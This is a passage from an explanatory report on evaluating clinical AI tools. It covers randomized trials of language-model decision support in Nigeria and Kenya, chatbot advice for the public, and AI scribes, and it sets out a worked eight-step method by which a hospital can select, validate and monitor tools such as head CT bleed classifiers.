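The workers said the tool helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The model's comments reduced the share of plans with a missing drug by 2.5 percentage points and the share with missing care instructions by 2.2 points. They also increased the number of tests the physicians thought useless from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

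Laboratory results were similar. With the model's comments, workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more urinary infection and anemia tests that did. They didn't catch more of the patients with any of the three conditions.

Academic physicians who only read the notes saw a much larger benefit than the physicians who had met the patients. They reviewed the plans for 59 patients, cases Abaluck and colleagues had chosen because the expected harm was large or had changed a lot. By their judgment, the model's comments cut the share of plans with an error by 15.8 percentage points. By the judgment of the physicians who had met those same patients, the cut was 3.6 points, which could be due to chance.

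The physicians on site may have been wrong. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more care. The academic physicians may have known more about the long-term risks, or the physicians on site may have known that these patients were unlikely to keep up the treatment. Either way, a hospital that judges an assistant by having experts read the notes may rate it much more favorably than one that also examines the patients.

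### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tested a similar tool on a larger scale. AI Consult checks a clinician's notes during the visit and shows comments and a green, yellow or red signal. In an earlier quality-improvement study of 39,849 visits, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Several of the authors work for OpenAI, whose model the tool uses. Patients' own reports hardly differed, with 3.8% not feeling better with the tool and 4.3% without it (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2026).

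The stronger test is a randomized trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in June 2026. They randomly gave AI Consult to 52 of 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The other 51 used the same record system with the tool switched off. Research assistants who didn't know which patients were in which group phoned them after 3 and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

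Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After the team adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were unevenly spread across the 16 clinics. One clinic contributed 585 patients to the control group and only 90 to the tool group.

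The trial may have missed a real benefit, because it was only large enough to detect a drop in failures of about half, from 2% to 1%, or more. Its best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, a reduction of about a quarter. The model cost four cents per patient, so the tool is a bargain if that estimate is right. But the data are also consistent with no benefit, and a trial that could detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays would need more than 100,000 patients.

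Experts who read 2,000 of the records judged the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans better in the group with the tool. The Nigerian results are a reason to be cautious about these ratings, especially since clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record. Prescribing for fever and treatment of high blood pressure, which more directly reflect what happens to the patient, didn't differ significantly between the groups.

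林 (2026), in *评测成绩亮眼，为何医疗大模型还走不进医院*, a Chinese news report, quotes the surgeon Chen Xiuyuan describing a recent Nature Medicine study from Uganda in which a fully automatic AI failed to improve patients' outcomes. This is probably the Kenyan trial, since the journal, date and result all match. AI Consult's advice did appear without anyone asking for it, but the tool was not fully automatic, because the clinical officers still made every decision.

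### Advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in medical situations, such as having a sudden, severe headache. Each person had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a search engine or a health website.

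When the researchers gave the full case descriptions directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models identified one less than 34.5% of the time. This was worse than the control group, whose odds of identifying a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. The models alone were right about what to do next in 56.3% of cases, while people using them were right in less than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

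The conversation records show that the models mentioned a relevant condition roughly 69% of the time. This was about 26 percentage points lower than when they had the full description, because they were working from people's messages instead. People then left about half of these correct suggestions out of their final answers.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues compared users' scores on the study's scenarios with the models' scores on MedQA exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenarios. They also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and struggled with different scenarios.

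The participants were healthy people who were paid £2.25 to read about someone else's symptoms. A person in real pain might describe their symptoms better, or might be too frightened to think clearly. The models also date from 2024. Still, a hospital that wants to put a chatbot on its website has good reason to test it with members of the public first.

### AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. It is meant mainly to help the doctor, so most trials measure doctors' time and burnout rather than patients' health.

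*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX, a competitor called Nabla, or no scribe. Nabla's users spent nearly 10% less time on documentation than the control group, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, while DAX produced no clear saving. But DAX did slightly more to make the work feel less demanding. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* reports that task load fell by 39.9 points with DAX and 31.7 with Nabla, on a scale that runs to 400. Evidence about one product therefore doesn't fully apply to another, even for a job as well defined as documentation.

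Two other randomized trials support the effect on burnout. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports that 66 Wisconsin clinicians received a scribe in three waves of 22, and their burnout scores fell by a clinically meaningful amount. In *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), physicians at Duke University tried competing scribes in random order. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, a review of these trials, describes a crossover trial of this kind in which burnout and note time both fell.

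Doctors know when they are using an AI scribe, so some of the improvement in their mood may come from expecting a new tool to help. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot study without random assignment, most doctors said they saved hours each week, but the record system's log showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day among the heavier users. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, which compares more than 1,800 users with 6,770 other clinicians, also reports modest time savings. Rebecca Mishuris, who co-wrote that study, thinks the savings are too small to fully explain the changes in burnout. Doctors may also value looking at the patient rather than the keyboard.

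The meta-analysis that reported the task-load figures also pooled studies of scribes' effect on documentation time, and its estimate was compatible with either a large saving or an increase. The range of effects on burnout expected at a new site also included no benefit. According to the burnout review, the randomized trial with the 9.5% time saving also found clinically significant errors that physicians had to correct. Checking for such errors reduces the time saved, and skipping the checks can leave errors in the patient's record.

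### How the benefit gets lost

Suppose a doctor is right in 70 of 100 cases, an AI is right in 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the AI will be right in 27 cases, and only the doctor will be right in seven. A doctor who could always tell which of them was right would get 97 cases right, and one who always followed the AI would get 90. But if the doctor switches to the AI's answer in a third of the disagreements, regardless of who is right, the doctor gains nine cases and loses about two, for a total of 77. That is better than the doctor alone but much worse than the AI alone, which is the usual result in studies with written cases.

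The Nigerian health workers were close to this last situation, but their model was less helpful. It made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and those on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the physician's as toward it. The workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones, which helps explain why their plans barely improved. A person in the loop is a safeguard only if that person can recognize bad advice, and the people who most need advice are often the least able to do so.

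In Kenya, the larger problem was that clinicians didn't follow sound advice. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts. The experts rated 92% safe and appropriate and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases, and the experts thought 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about the advice were unjustified. Since so few alerts were bad, most of those decisions must have involved good advice that a clinician ignored or followed only in part.

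Clinicians can still act on wrong advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), a study in African primary care, found that the tool's comments led clinicians to fully remove a risk from their original notes in 118 visits (8%). But clinicians took up harmful and beneficial suggestions unevenly, so the study calls for local safeguards.

Physicians in the NOHARM study also often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had recommended. If they had added everything it suggested to their own ideas, they would have scored higher than both the plans they submitted and the model's advice in their chats. The physicians who used the chat sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case, but sending more wasn't associated with higher scores, so telling doctors to chat longer is unlikely to solve the problem.

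People also leave out information that the tool needs. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Doctors normally fill such gaps by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66. A benchmark that supplies a complete history therefore gives the model much of what it needs for the diagnosis. Scribes can also miss information. Chen points out that a surgeon who sees signs of lung cancer on a scan may not say so aloud in front of the patient, in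 which case the scribe can't record it.

Long answers make good advice easier to miss. Chen says doctors have the energy to read 400 or 500 Chinese characters, but that an output of several thousand is almost useless in practice. In the Nigerian study, eight of 18 health workers called the advice too long and wordy, although the researchers had designed the prompt to keep it short. Benchmarks can encourage developers to make answers longer, because a test that penalizes omissions favors models that mention everything. Wu and colleagues found that penalizing long answers barely changed the models' ranking, but a hospital can't infer from that how much of each answer its doctors would read.

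### Loss of skill

A tool can also change how well people work without it. In a Polish study published in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced a system that highlights suspicious growths. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. One explanation is that the doctors had got used to waiting for the software to point out growths.

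The study was observational, so it can't prove this. It compared different patients at different times, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have been busier or more tired, and the study had no comparison group of similar clinics without AI. It covered only a few months, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts.

Even so, a fall of that size is worth taking seriously. Most trials compare people who have AI with people who don't, over a few weeks or months. They would miss a slow decline in skill and the harm that results when the software is down or makes a mistake that somebody needs to catch. A hospital could check for such a decline by having its doctors do some of their work without the tool and tracking the results. Agweyu and colleagues also ask whether designers could build tools that strengthen clinicians' reasoning instead of replacing it, but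 their trial didn't test that.

### Do the results apply to the next version?

By the time a trial is published, the maker has often replaced the product it tested. The Swedish trial began enrolling women in 2021, almost five years before its final results. The Kenyan trial used GPT-4o, which was well behind the leading models when the trial was published. Agweyu and colleagues regard their findings as a record of one moment rather than a fixed estimate of what AI can do. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but think it is unclear whether the people using them will do better.

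Whether a newer model would improve care depends largely on why the old one failed. The models in the UK study named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they had all the facts, so more medical knowledge could hardly have helped. A model that asked better questions and ended with one clear recommendation might have. In Kenya, more accurate red alerts would have changed little if clinicians kept ignoring them. A newer model might catch dangers that GPT-4o missed altogether, but a review of red alerts can't show how many of those there were.

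A more accurate model may improve care only slightly. The invented doctor is right in 70% of cases. If the AI's accuracy rises from 90% to 95% and the doctor still gives way in a third of disagreements, the pair's accuracy rises only from about 77% to 78%. A negative trial of an old model is therefore weak evidence about how well a new model performs alone, but fairly good evidence about what happens when people use a tool in the same way.

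Favorable results carry over more safely to a new version that does the same job in the same workflow. The maker of a mammography product could run both versions on stored exams from the trial and check whether the new one sends more of the cancers to a single reader. If it doesn't, the trial remains good evidence. Letting the software clear low-risk exams without a radiologist is a different task, which the Swedish trial didn't test.

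Rerunning old cases is not enough to test an updated language model, because an update can change how long the answers are, how confident they sound and how often the model asks a question, all of which affect what people do with the advice. A small study in which clinicians use the old and new versions on the same cases could show whether the update leads them to follow more of the good advice and less of the bad. It would be much cheaper than repeating a trial with thousands of patients.

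## How can a hospital choose a tool for one task?

A hospital can choose by defining the task, judging how much harm each kind of error does, and testing candidate tools against current practice on its own patients. Several published methods cover parts of this work. Most help a buyer choose among language models or decide whether to accept one proposed product, and hardly any compare a language model with a conventional tool.

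### Existing selection methods

Li and colleagues turned their review into an online selector for clinicians. The clinician answers questions about the type of input and output, the task, the kind of access and the cost, and a decision tree uses the answers to suggest suitable language models. The tree relies on counts of how often each model did best in its own study, and Li and colleagues warn against reading these counts as a ranking. The tree also groups together tasks with very different risks. It treats both recommending a treatment plan and writing a clinical letter as text generation, although a bad treatment plan can do far more harm than a bad letter.

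*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025) proposed a Model Selection Methodology for developers choosing a language model to train further, with medicine as the example. The developer first removes models that can't do the job, cost too much to run or have an unsuitable license, then considers features such as medical training, languages and maintenance. Finally, the developer compares benchmark scores and runs a trial on their own data. This order saves work because only a few models reach the trial. But "task" means a broad category such as text generation, and the method has no step for assessing how an error would affect a patient. It also uses downloads from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, as a possible sign of trust, although the most downloaded text-generation model there in September 2025 was GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

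*Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford Health Care assesses the whole workflow around an AI model to judge whether the model is fair, useful and reliable. The staff define the problem, look for existing alternatives, simulate how much benefit the available staff could deliver, project the costs and interview people about ethical concerns. If the proposal advances, they plan the installation, a silent run and monitoring.

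Two of the first six proposals went ahead. One that didn't was a tool to look for heart attacks in the emergency department, which would have affected only about 150 patients a year. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $200,000 to integrate one model into a workflow. At $200,000, the first-year cost would be over $1,300 per patient for the heart attack tool, but less than $6 per patient for a documentation tool that did go ahead and affected 35,000 patients.

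*An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* points out that FURM has no specific performance test for deciding whether to proceed. When staff wanted GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages, the Stanford team examined only the ethical questions before a pilot, because it thought estimates of usefulness and cost were unnecessary. The later trials of AI scribes are a good reason to make those estimates for writing tools too, since one product saved time and another did not clearly do so.

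The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US membership body, focuses on how hospitals govern AI. CHAI (2024) set out a sequence of local validation, a small pilot and then wider use with monitoring. In September 2025, CHAI and the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published guidance that they describe as "an initial, high-level document". Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists the guidance's seven elements, which include governance, privacy and monitoring.

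Two later releases are more practical. CHAI (2025) published testing frameworks for four uses, including clinical decision support and finding information in patient records. The playbooks from CHAI (2026) cover eight areas, from AI policy to managing outside suppliers, and prepare hospitals for a voluntary certification that the Joint Commission is developing.

In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) sets out what evidence a digital product should have on performance, value and deployment in its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies*. The framework has separate standards for products that a health service adopts early to gather evidence. NICE added requirements for AI in August 2022, according to HTN's *NICE updates evidence standards framework to include AI and data-driven tech* (2022). NICE also assesses individual products and bases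 its recommendations on clinical and cost effectiveness, with a separate process for products that have little evidence so far, according to Unwin, Njoroge and colleagues in *NICE EVALUATIONS OF AI AND DIGITAL TECHNOLOGIES*.

*A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* (Wells, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed review that a large US hospital group developed. Data scientists work through a set of questions with the leader who wants the product, and together they rate its risk as low, moderate or high. *FUTURE-AI* (2023), an international consensus guideline, is the most explicit about comparisons. It recommends testing an AI tool against the standard of care, such as conventional risk predictors.

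| Method | What the user decides | Is a language model compared with a conventional tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Which language model to use | No |
| Sayed and Schuldt | Which language model to train further | No |
| Callahan and colleagues | Whether to deploy one proposed model | Only if staff find a conventional tool when they look for alternatives |
| Joint Commission and CHAI | How to govern AI | Not among the seven elements |
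| NICE | Whether the evidence supports one product | Only if a conventional tool is part of current care |
| Wells and colleagues | Whether one product is safe to introduce | No, and simple scores fall outside the review |
| *FUTURE-AI* | Whether a tool is trustworthy and ready for use | Yes, if a conventional risk predictor is the standard of care |

The gap matters most for predictions from tables of patient data. A hospital could complete most of these reviews and still buy a language model to predict readmissions, without learning that a logistic regression would predict them better.

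### Eight steps

Together with the evidence on each kind of tool, these methods suggest the following order of work:

1. Define the task and the harm of each kind of error.
2. List the options, including current practice and a simple conventional tool.
3. Remove options that can't do the job, and use rankings only to shorten the rest of the list.
4. Check the published evidence on the same type of data and similar patients.
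5. Test the remaining options on local patients.
6. Run the best one silently alongside care.
7. Introduce it in stages and monitor it.
8. Retest it after each change of version.

### Defining the task and its errors

The task definition has to include what people will do with the output. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine*, an expert consensus, advises emergency physicians to find the exact point in their work where a recommendation would appear, then judge whether anyone could act on it given staffing, CT queues and the number of alerts they already receive. For example, a flag on a head CT helps only if a radiologist is free to open the scan.

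The task may also have a time limit. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula contrast emergency triage, which can require an answer in under a second, with advice on a rare disease, where a minute is acceptable.

The harm of an error depends on the same details. If software only moves suspicious head CTs to the front of the queue, a scan with a missed bleed stays in its normal place and the patient waits longer. A false alarm takes a radiologist's attention and pushes other scans back. If the hospital let the software clear scans without a radiologist, a patient with a missed bleed could go home untreated.

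Before testing anything, the hospital can ask its radiologists and emergency doctors how many false alarms they would accept to have one more bleed flagged. If they answer after seeing the results, they may pick a number that favors the product they already like.

### From a long list to a short one

Current practice belongs on the list because the hospital can always keep it, and so does a simple conventional tool, which may provide much of the benefit at little cost. The value of an expensive product is the benefit it adds over the best cheap option. For readmissions, the simple tool could be a logistic regression fitted to the hospital's own records. For head CTs, it could be a rule that moves patients on blood thinners to the front of the queue.

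The emergency department that received three offers can drop the clinical assistant immediately, because it doesn't read scans. The cleared classifier and the multimodal model remain.

If the list includes a dozen language models, a ranking, preferably one based on similar medical work, is a reasonable way to cut them to about five. The hospital shouldn't drop a model for being a point or two behind, or drop a conventional tool because no ranking includes it.

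Next, the buyer checks whether the published evidence covers the hospital's intended task, type of data and kind of patient, and whether the version tested is the one on sale. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) advises hospitals to ask for a product's model card, a short document on its data, performance and limits, and for the maker's evidence on bias. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) contains sample contract language and a long list of questions for sellers. Wells and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the authority to reject a request that arrives without adequate documents, because reviewers otherwise lose time searching for the information.

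In the head CT example, the classifier is likely to have published results on emergency scans, while the latest multimodal models have hardly any for this task. This doesn't prove they would do worse, but the hospital would have to get nearly all its evidence about them from its own test.

### How many local scans are enough?

Some frameworks allow hospitals to skip local validation for imaging products. Wells and colleagues consider local validation unnecessary when the developers' data are likely to be very similar to the hospital's, and they give radiology images as an example. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* reports that UW Health, a Wisconsin hospital group, doesn't always review an approved device whose performance is well known and whose model it can't modify. Several cleared head CT classifiers performed disappointingly in local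 tests in Denmark and Stockholm, which is strong evidence against this exception.

The number of scans the hospital needs depends on how precise an answer it wants. For sensitivity, the usual formula is:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of scans with bleeding, p is the expected sensitivity, d is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the hospital expects a sensitivity of 92% and wants to measure it to within 5 percentage points, it needs 114 scans with bleeding (1.96² × 0.92 × 0.08 / 0.05² ≈ 113.1, rounded up). If 5% of its scans show bleeding, it has to collect about 2,280 scans to find that many. A department that does 10,000 head CTs a year would need about 12 weeks to collect them.

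Halving the margin of error for sensitivity to 2.5 points would take four times as many scans, or about 9,000. Specificity is much easier to estimate precisely because the original 2,280 scans would include 2,166 without bleeding, enough to measure a specificity of 94% to within about one point.

A faster method is to take 114 scans with known bleeding from the archive and add a few hundred without. The hospital can calculate sensitivity and specificity from these, but it has to recalculate the share of flags that are correct using the rate of bleeding among its usual scans. The scans that radiologists reported as bleeds may also be the obvious ones, which would make a tool look more sensitive than it is.

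Someone also has to decide which scans actually show bleeding. Rereading all 2,280 would take a lot of expert time. It is quicker to reread every scan on which the tool and the original report disagree, plus a random sample of those on which they agree. If the tool has a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 94%, they would disagree on about 140 scans. The random sample matters because the tool and the original radiologist can miss the same bleed.

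### Subgroup checks

A tool can perform well on average but badly for one group of patients. Suppose it flags 95 of 100 bleeds in patients who have never had brain surgery and 10 of 14 in patients who have. Its sensitivity is 92% overall but only 71% in the second group. With so few patients in that group, the true figure could plausibly be from about 45% to 88%.

To measure the tool's sensitivity to within 5 percentage points in each of four patient groups, the hospital would need about 114 bleeds per group. Few hospitals can collect that many for every group, and if the staff look at 20 groups, one may well look bad by chance. It is therefore better to choose in advance a few groups that the staff have a specific reason to worry about. For head CTs, these might be children, patients with earlier surgery, and patients scanned on an older machine.

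Wells and colleagues also have reviewers ask whether the tool performs well in all key groups and whether it systematically underestimates or overestimates anyone's risk. The characteristics they list include race, sex, age, disability, language and income.

A model can be equally accurate for every group without benefiting every group. Stanford assessed a model meant to help cancer patients avoid unplanned emergency visits. Its developers had trained it on patients who came to the emergency department, so it might direct nurses toward people who already tend to seek care. Another Stanford model was meant to reduce missed cases of artery disease among patients who were not white men, but most patients in the planned program were white. A hospital can find such problems by checking who would receive help, as well as how often the model is right.

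### A worked choice between two head CT tools

The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital tests two tools on 10,000 head CT scans, 500 of which show bleeding. Tool A has a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 94%. Tool B has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. The hospital also considers flagging nothing, or flagging every patient on blood thinners, which would have a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 90%.

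| Option | Bleeds flagged | Bleeds missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 460 | 40 | 570 | 93.9% |
| Tool B | 400 | 100 | 285 | 96.2% |
| Blood-thinner rule | 150 | 350 | 950 | 87.0% |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 500 | 0 | 95.0% |

Tool B is more accurate than Tool A, but a tool that never flagged a scan would be too. Accuracy gives a missed bleed and a false alarm equal weight, and 95% of the scans have no bleeding, so it mostly measures how well a tool avoids false alarms.

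Net benefit gives the two errors different weights. Let G be the gain from flagging a bleed and H the harm of a false alarm. The total value of a tool is the number of true positives times G, minus the number of false positives times H. Dividing by G and by the number of scans, N, gives:

Net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × (H / G)

Flagging nothing has a net benefit of zero. Compared with Tool B, Tool A flags 60 more bleeds and raises 285 more false alarms, so A is better if 60 × G is greater than 285 × H. Since 285 / 60 = 4.75, A is better if the benefit of flagging one more bleed is greater than the harm of 4.75 false alarms.

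The next table gives the net benefit per 10,000 scans. A value of 403 means the tool is worth as much as one that flagged 403 bleeds with no false alarms.

| One more bleed flagged is worth | Tool A | Tool B | Blood-thinner rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 false alarms | 175.0 | 257.5 | −325.0 |
| 4.75 false alarms | 340.0 | 340.0 | −50.0 |
| 10 false alarms | 403.0 | 371.5 | 55.0 |
| 20 false alarms | 431.5 | 385.8 | 102.5 |

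The doctors don't have to agree on an exact value. If one would accept 10 false alarms to catch one more bleed and another would accept 50, both should choose A. If their answers range from 3 to 10, they need to discuss why they disagree.

Equivalently, a hospital can ask how likely bleeding must be before a doctor wants to open the scan early. A doctor who would open it at a probability of 1 in 11 accepts ten false alarms for each bleed. The break-even point of 4.75 corresponds to a probability of about 17%. Wells and colleagues suggest decision curve analysis, which plots net benefit over a range of these probabilities to show where one tool overtakes another.

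If the department does 10,000 scans a year, Tool A would flag about one more bleed a week than Tool B and raise fewer than six extra false alarms a week. Most emergency doctors would probably accept that. But the calculation assumes that radiologists respond to every flag. If A's extra false alarms led them to ignore more than 60 of its 460 correct flags, or 13%, A would lose its advantage.

The break-even point also depends on how common bleeding is. It would be about 3.1 false alarms at the Danish hospital's rate of 7.5%, about 5.3 at the Stockholm hospital's rate of 4.5%, and 12.25 where only 2% of scans show bleeding. Two hospitals with the same values could therefore reasonably buy different tools.

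Before choosing, the hospital should ask both makers whether they can change the alarm threshold. Tool B may simply have a stricter setting. If lowering its threshold raised its sensitivity to 92% and left its specificity above 94%, B would be better than A however the hospital weighs false alarms against missed cases.

### Running silently, then introducing the tool

Callahan and colleagues use the silent run to check that the data arrive correctly, that inputs and outputs look like those in the earlier test, and that neither changes over the weeks. A hospital without enough stored scans can collect the 2,280 it needs during the silent run.

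A silent run can also measure delays, which stored scans can't. Even a correct flag is useless if it arrives after the radiologist has opened the scan. If one in eight of Tool A's correct flags came too late, its useful sensitivity would fall from 92% to about 80%, the same as Tool B's if none of Tool B's flags were late. Tool B would then be the better choice, because it raises half as many false alarms.

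The hospital should set a pass mark before the run starts, which would add the performance test that FURM lacks. For example, it could require the low end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to be at least 85%. If the tool flagged 105 of 114 bleeds, the interval would run from about 86% to 96%, so the tool would narrowly pass.

Callahan and colleagues call the next stage a loud deployment, in which staff see the tool's output and act on it. They suggest assigning the tool's use at random where possible. A hospital could show staff the flags for a random half of scans and compare how long patients with bleeding wait for a diagnosis. If the wait is no shorter when staff see the flags, the tool isn't serving its purpose, even if it is accurate.

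### Monitoring and retesting

The monitoring plans in FURM cover the model's accuracy, how staff respond to it and what happens to patients, and they state in advance when to update or retire it. Wells and colleagues require a named leader to confirm at regular intervals that:

- staff still use the tool for its approved purpose;
- the data and the workflow haven't changed substantially;
- the expected benefit is appearing;
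- no new risks or regulatory concerns have come up.

UW Health also tracks the alarm rate and the number of patients staff have to investigate for each case they find. In the invented example, Tool A raises about 2.2 flags for each bleed and Tool B about 1.7. If such a figure suddenly rises, something has probably changed in the patients, the scanner or the software.

Missed bleeds are easy to count as long as radiologists still read every scan. The example department sees about 42 bleeds a month, so Tool A should miss three or four. Suppose the hospital investigates any month with eight or more misses. If the tool is still working as before, about one month in 60 will reach that number by chance. If its sensitivity has fallen to 80%, about six months in ten will, so the hospital would probably notice within two months. A hospital with a tenth as many bleeds would have to combine many months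 of data.

Hospitals can have an outside supplier monitor an AI tool, including the company that provides their record system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*. But a company that monitors its own product has a commercial reason not to search thoroughly for faults. The hospital can guard against this by keeping its own count of misses and false alarms.

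When the maker releases a new version, the hospital can run it on the scans from the original local test. Comparing the versions scan by scan is more informative than comparing their averages. Suppose the new version misses six bleeds that the old one caught and catches none that the old one missed. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a result this one-sided only about 3% of the time. This test works only if the hospital keeps the scans private, since the maker could otherwise train on them. The hospital must also be able to run both versions, which the Danish team could not do, so the contract should require notice of updates and a period in which both versions are available.

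The hospital should also retest the tool after a change in scanner or patients, even if the software stays the same. For a language model, it should also repeat the test after changing the prompt, and have a few clinicians try the new version to see whether they use its advice differently.

### Matching the evidence to the risk

Few hospitals have the staff and data to do all eight steps thoroughly for every product, so the effort should depend on how much harm an error could cause. Wells and colleagues start with ten screening questions, which cover whether the product could cause more than minor harm, supports diagnosis or billing, uses sensitive data, or is hard to monitor. If nothing raises a concern, the product is low risk and needs no in-depth review. About half of the products in their hospital group pass this screening. A committee discusses the high-risk products and can approve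 them, limit them to a pilot or refuse them.

Sorting requests to the hospital's IT help desk is low-risk, because if a language model sends a request to the wrong team, somebody forwards it. The hospital could have staff check 100 sorted requests and start using the model the same week. If they found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%, which is acceptable for IT requests.

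Clearing normal head CTs without a radiologist is a high-risk task for software. Tool A would be unsuitable because it would give a false all-clear to 40 patients with bleeding in every 10,000 scans. To show with 95% confidence that a tool misses fewer than 1% of bleeds, the hospital would need to test it on about 300 scans with bleeding and find no misses. If 5% of scans show bleeding, that would take about 6,000 scans. Even after that test, the hospital would need a trial that tracks patient outcomes.

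Flagging scans that a radiologist will read anyway falls between these two examples. The type of product also affects the risk rating. Under the FAIR-AI questions, a general-purpose model that analyzes scans without FDA clearance is automatically high risk, while a classifier cleared for that exact use can be moderate risk. The buyer's legal duties are separate from this rating.

### Routing each case to a specialized model

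A hospital can route cases to different models, most simply with a fixed rule for each task. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities*, tested 18 language models on 5,000 items and found that medical models tended to do better at diagnosis, while strong general models often did better at decision support and dialogue. They suggest dividing the work accordingly. But all the models struggled to predict length of stay, so a router should also be able to choose a conventional tool, since no language model may be good enough for that task.

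A more ambitious approach is to choose a model for each patient. *Picking the Right Specialist* (Saha, Strong and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolSelect, which routes questions about chest X-rays among 55 models. For each model, it stores 16 to 64 example images with the correct answers and the model's outputs. When a new X-ray arrives, ToolSelect gives most weight to the examples that resemble it and sends the case to the model it estimates is likely to do best.

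Saha and colleagues compared it with the best single model, ten other routing methods, and a perfect router that always picks the best model for each case. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Best single model | Best of ten other routers | ToolSelect | Perfect router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, Open-I X-rays (F1) | 13.4 | 12.0 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| Disease detection, VinDr X-rays (F1) | 24.8 | 24.4 | 59.9 | 66.2 |
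| Written reports (F1 for clinical content) | 16.3 | 22.4 | 24.2 | 27.7 |
| Multiple-choice questions (accuracy) | 63.2% | 63.7% | 72.0% | 96.5% |

ToolSelect did best on all four tests, but most routing methods were not worth using. On the multiple-choice questions, nine of the other ten did worse than using the best single model for every question.

The most accurate single disease detector on the VinDr X-rays was right 75.7% of the time but had an average sensitivity of only 6.9%. One router matched its results exactly, so a hospital that judged routers by accuracy could have chosen a system that missed nearly all the disease.

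Routing probably doesn't account for all of ToolSelect's lead on disease detection. Saha and colleagues trained ToolSelect on one part of the Open-I and VinDr collections and tested it on another. The single models were trained on other data and weren't adjusted to these collections. A fairer comparison would also use the training part to adjust the best single model's thresholds, then test both systems on X-rays from a hospital that contributed no data to either.

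Routing each case to a specialized model helps only if the router chooses correctly often enough. Suppose each specialized model is right in 95% of the cases that suit it and 60% of the others, while one broad model is right in 90% of all cases. If the router picks the suitable specialized model 80% of the time, the routed system is right in only 88% of cases, so the broad model is better. The router would have to choose correctly about 86% of the time to match it.

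A hospital therefore has to validate the router and its models together as one tool, with the same local test, silent run and monitoring as any other. Good results for each model separately don't show that the router will send it the right cases. Retesting also takes more work, because an update to any model can make the router's stored examples out of date. With ten models that each change twice a year, the hospital would have to retest the system up to 20 times a year.

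## What evidence do regulators require before a tool is used?

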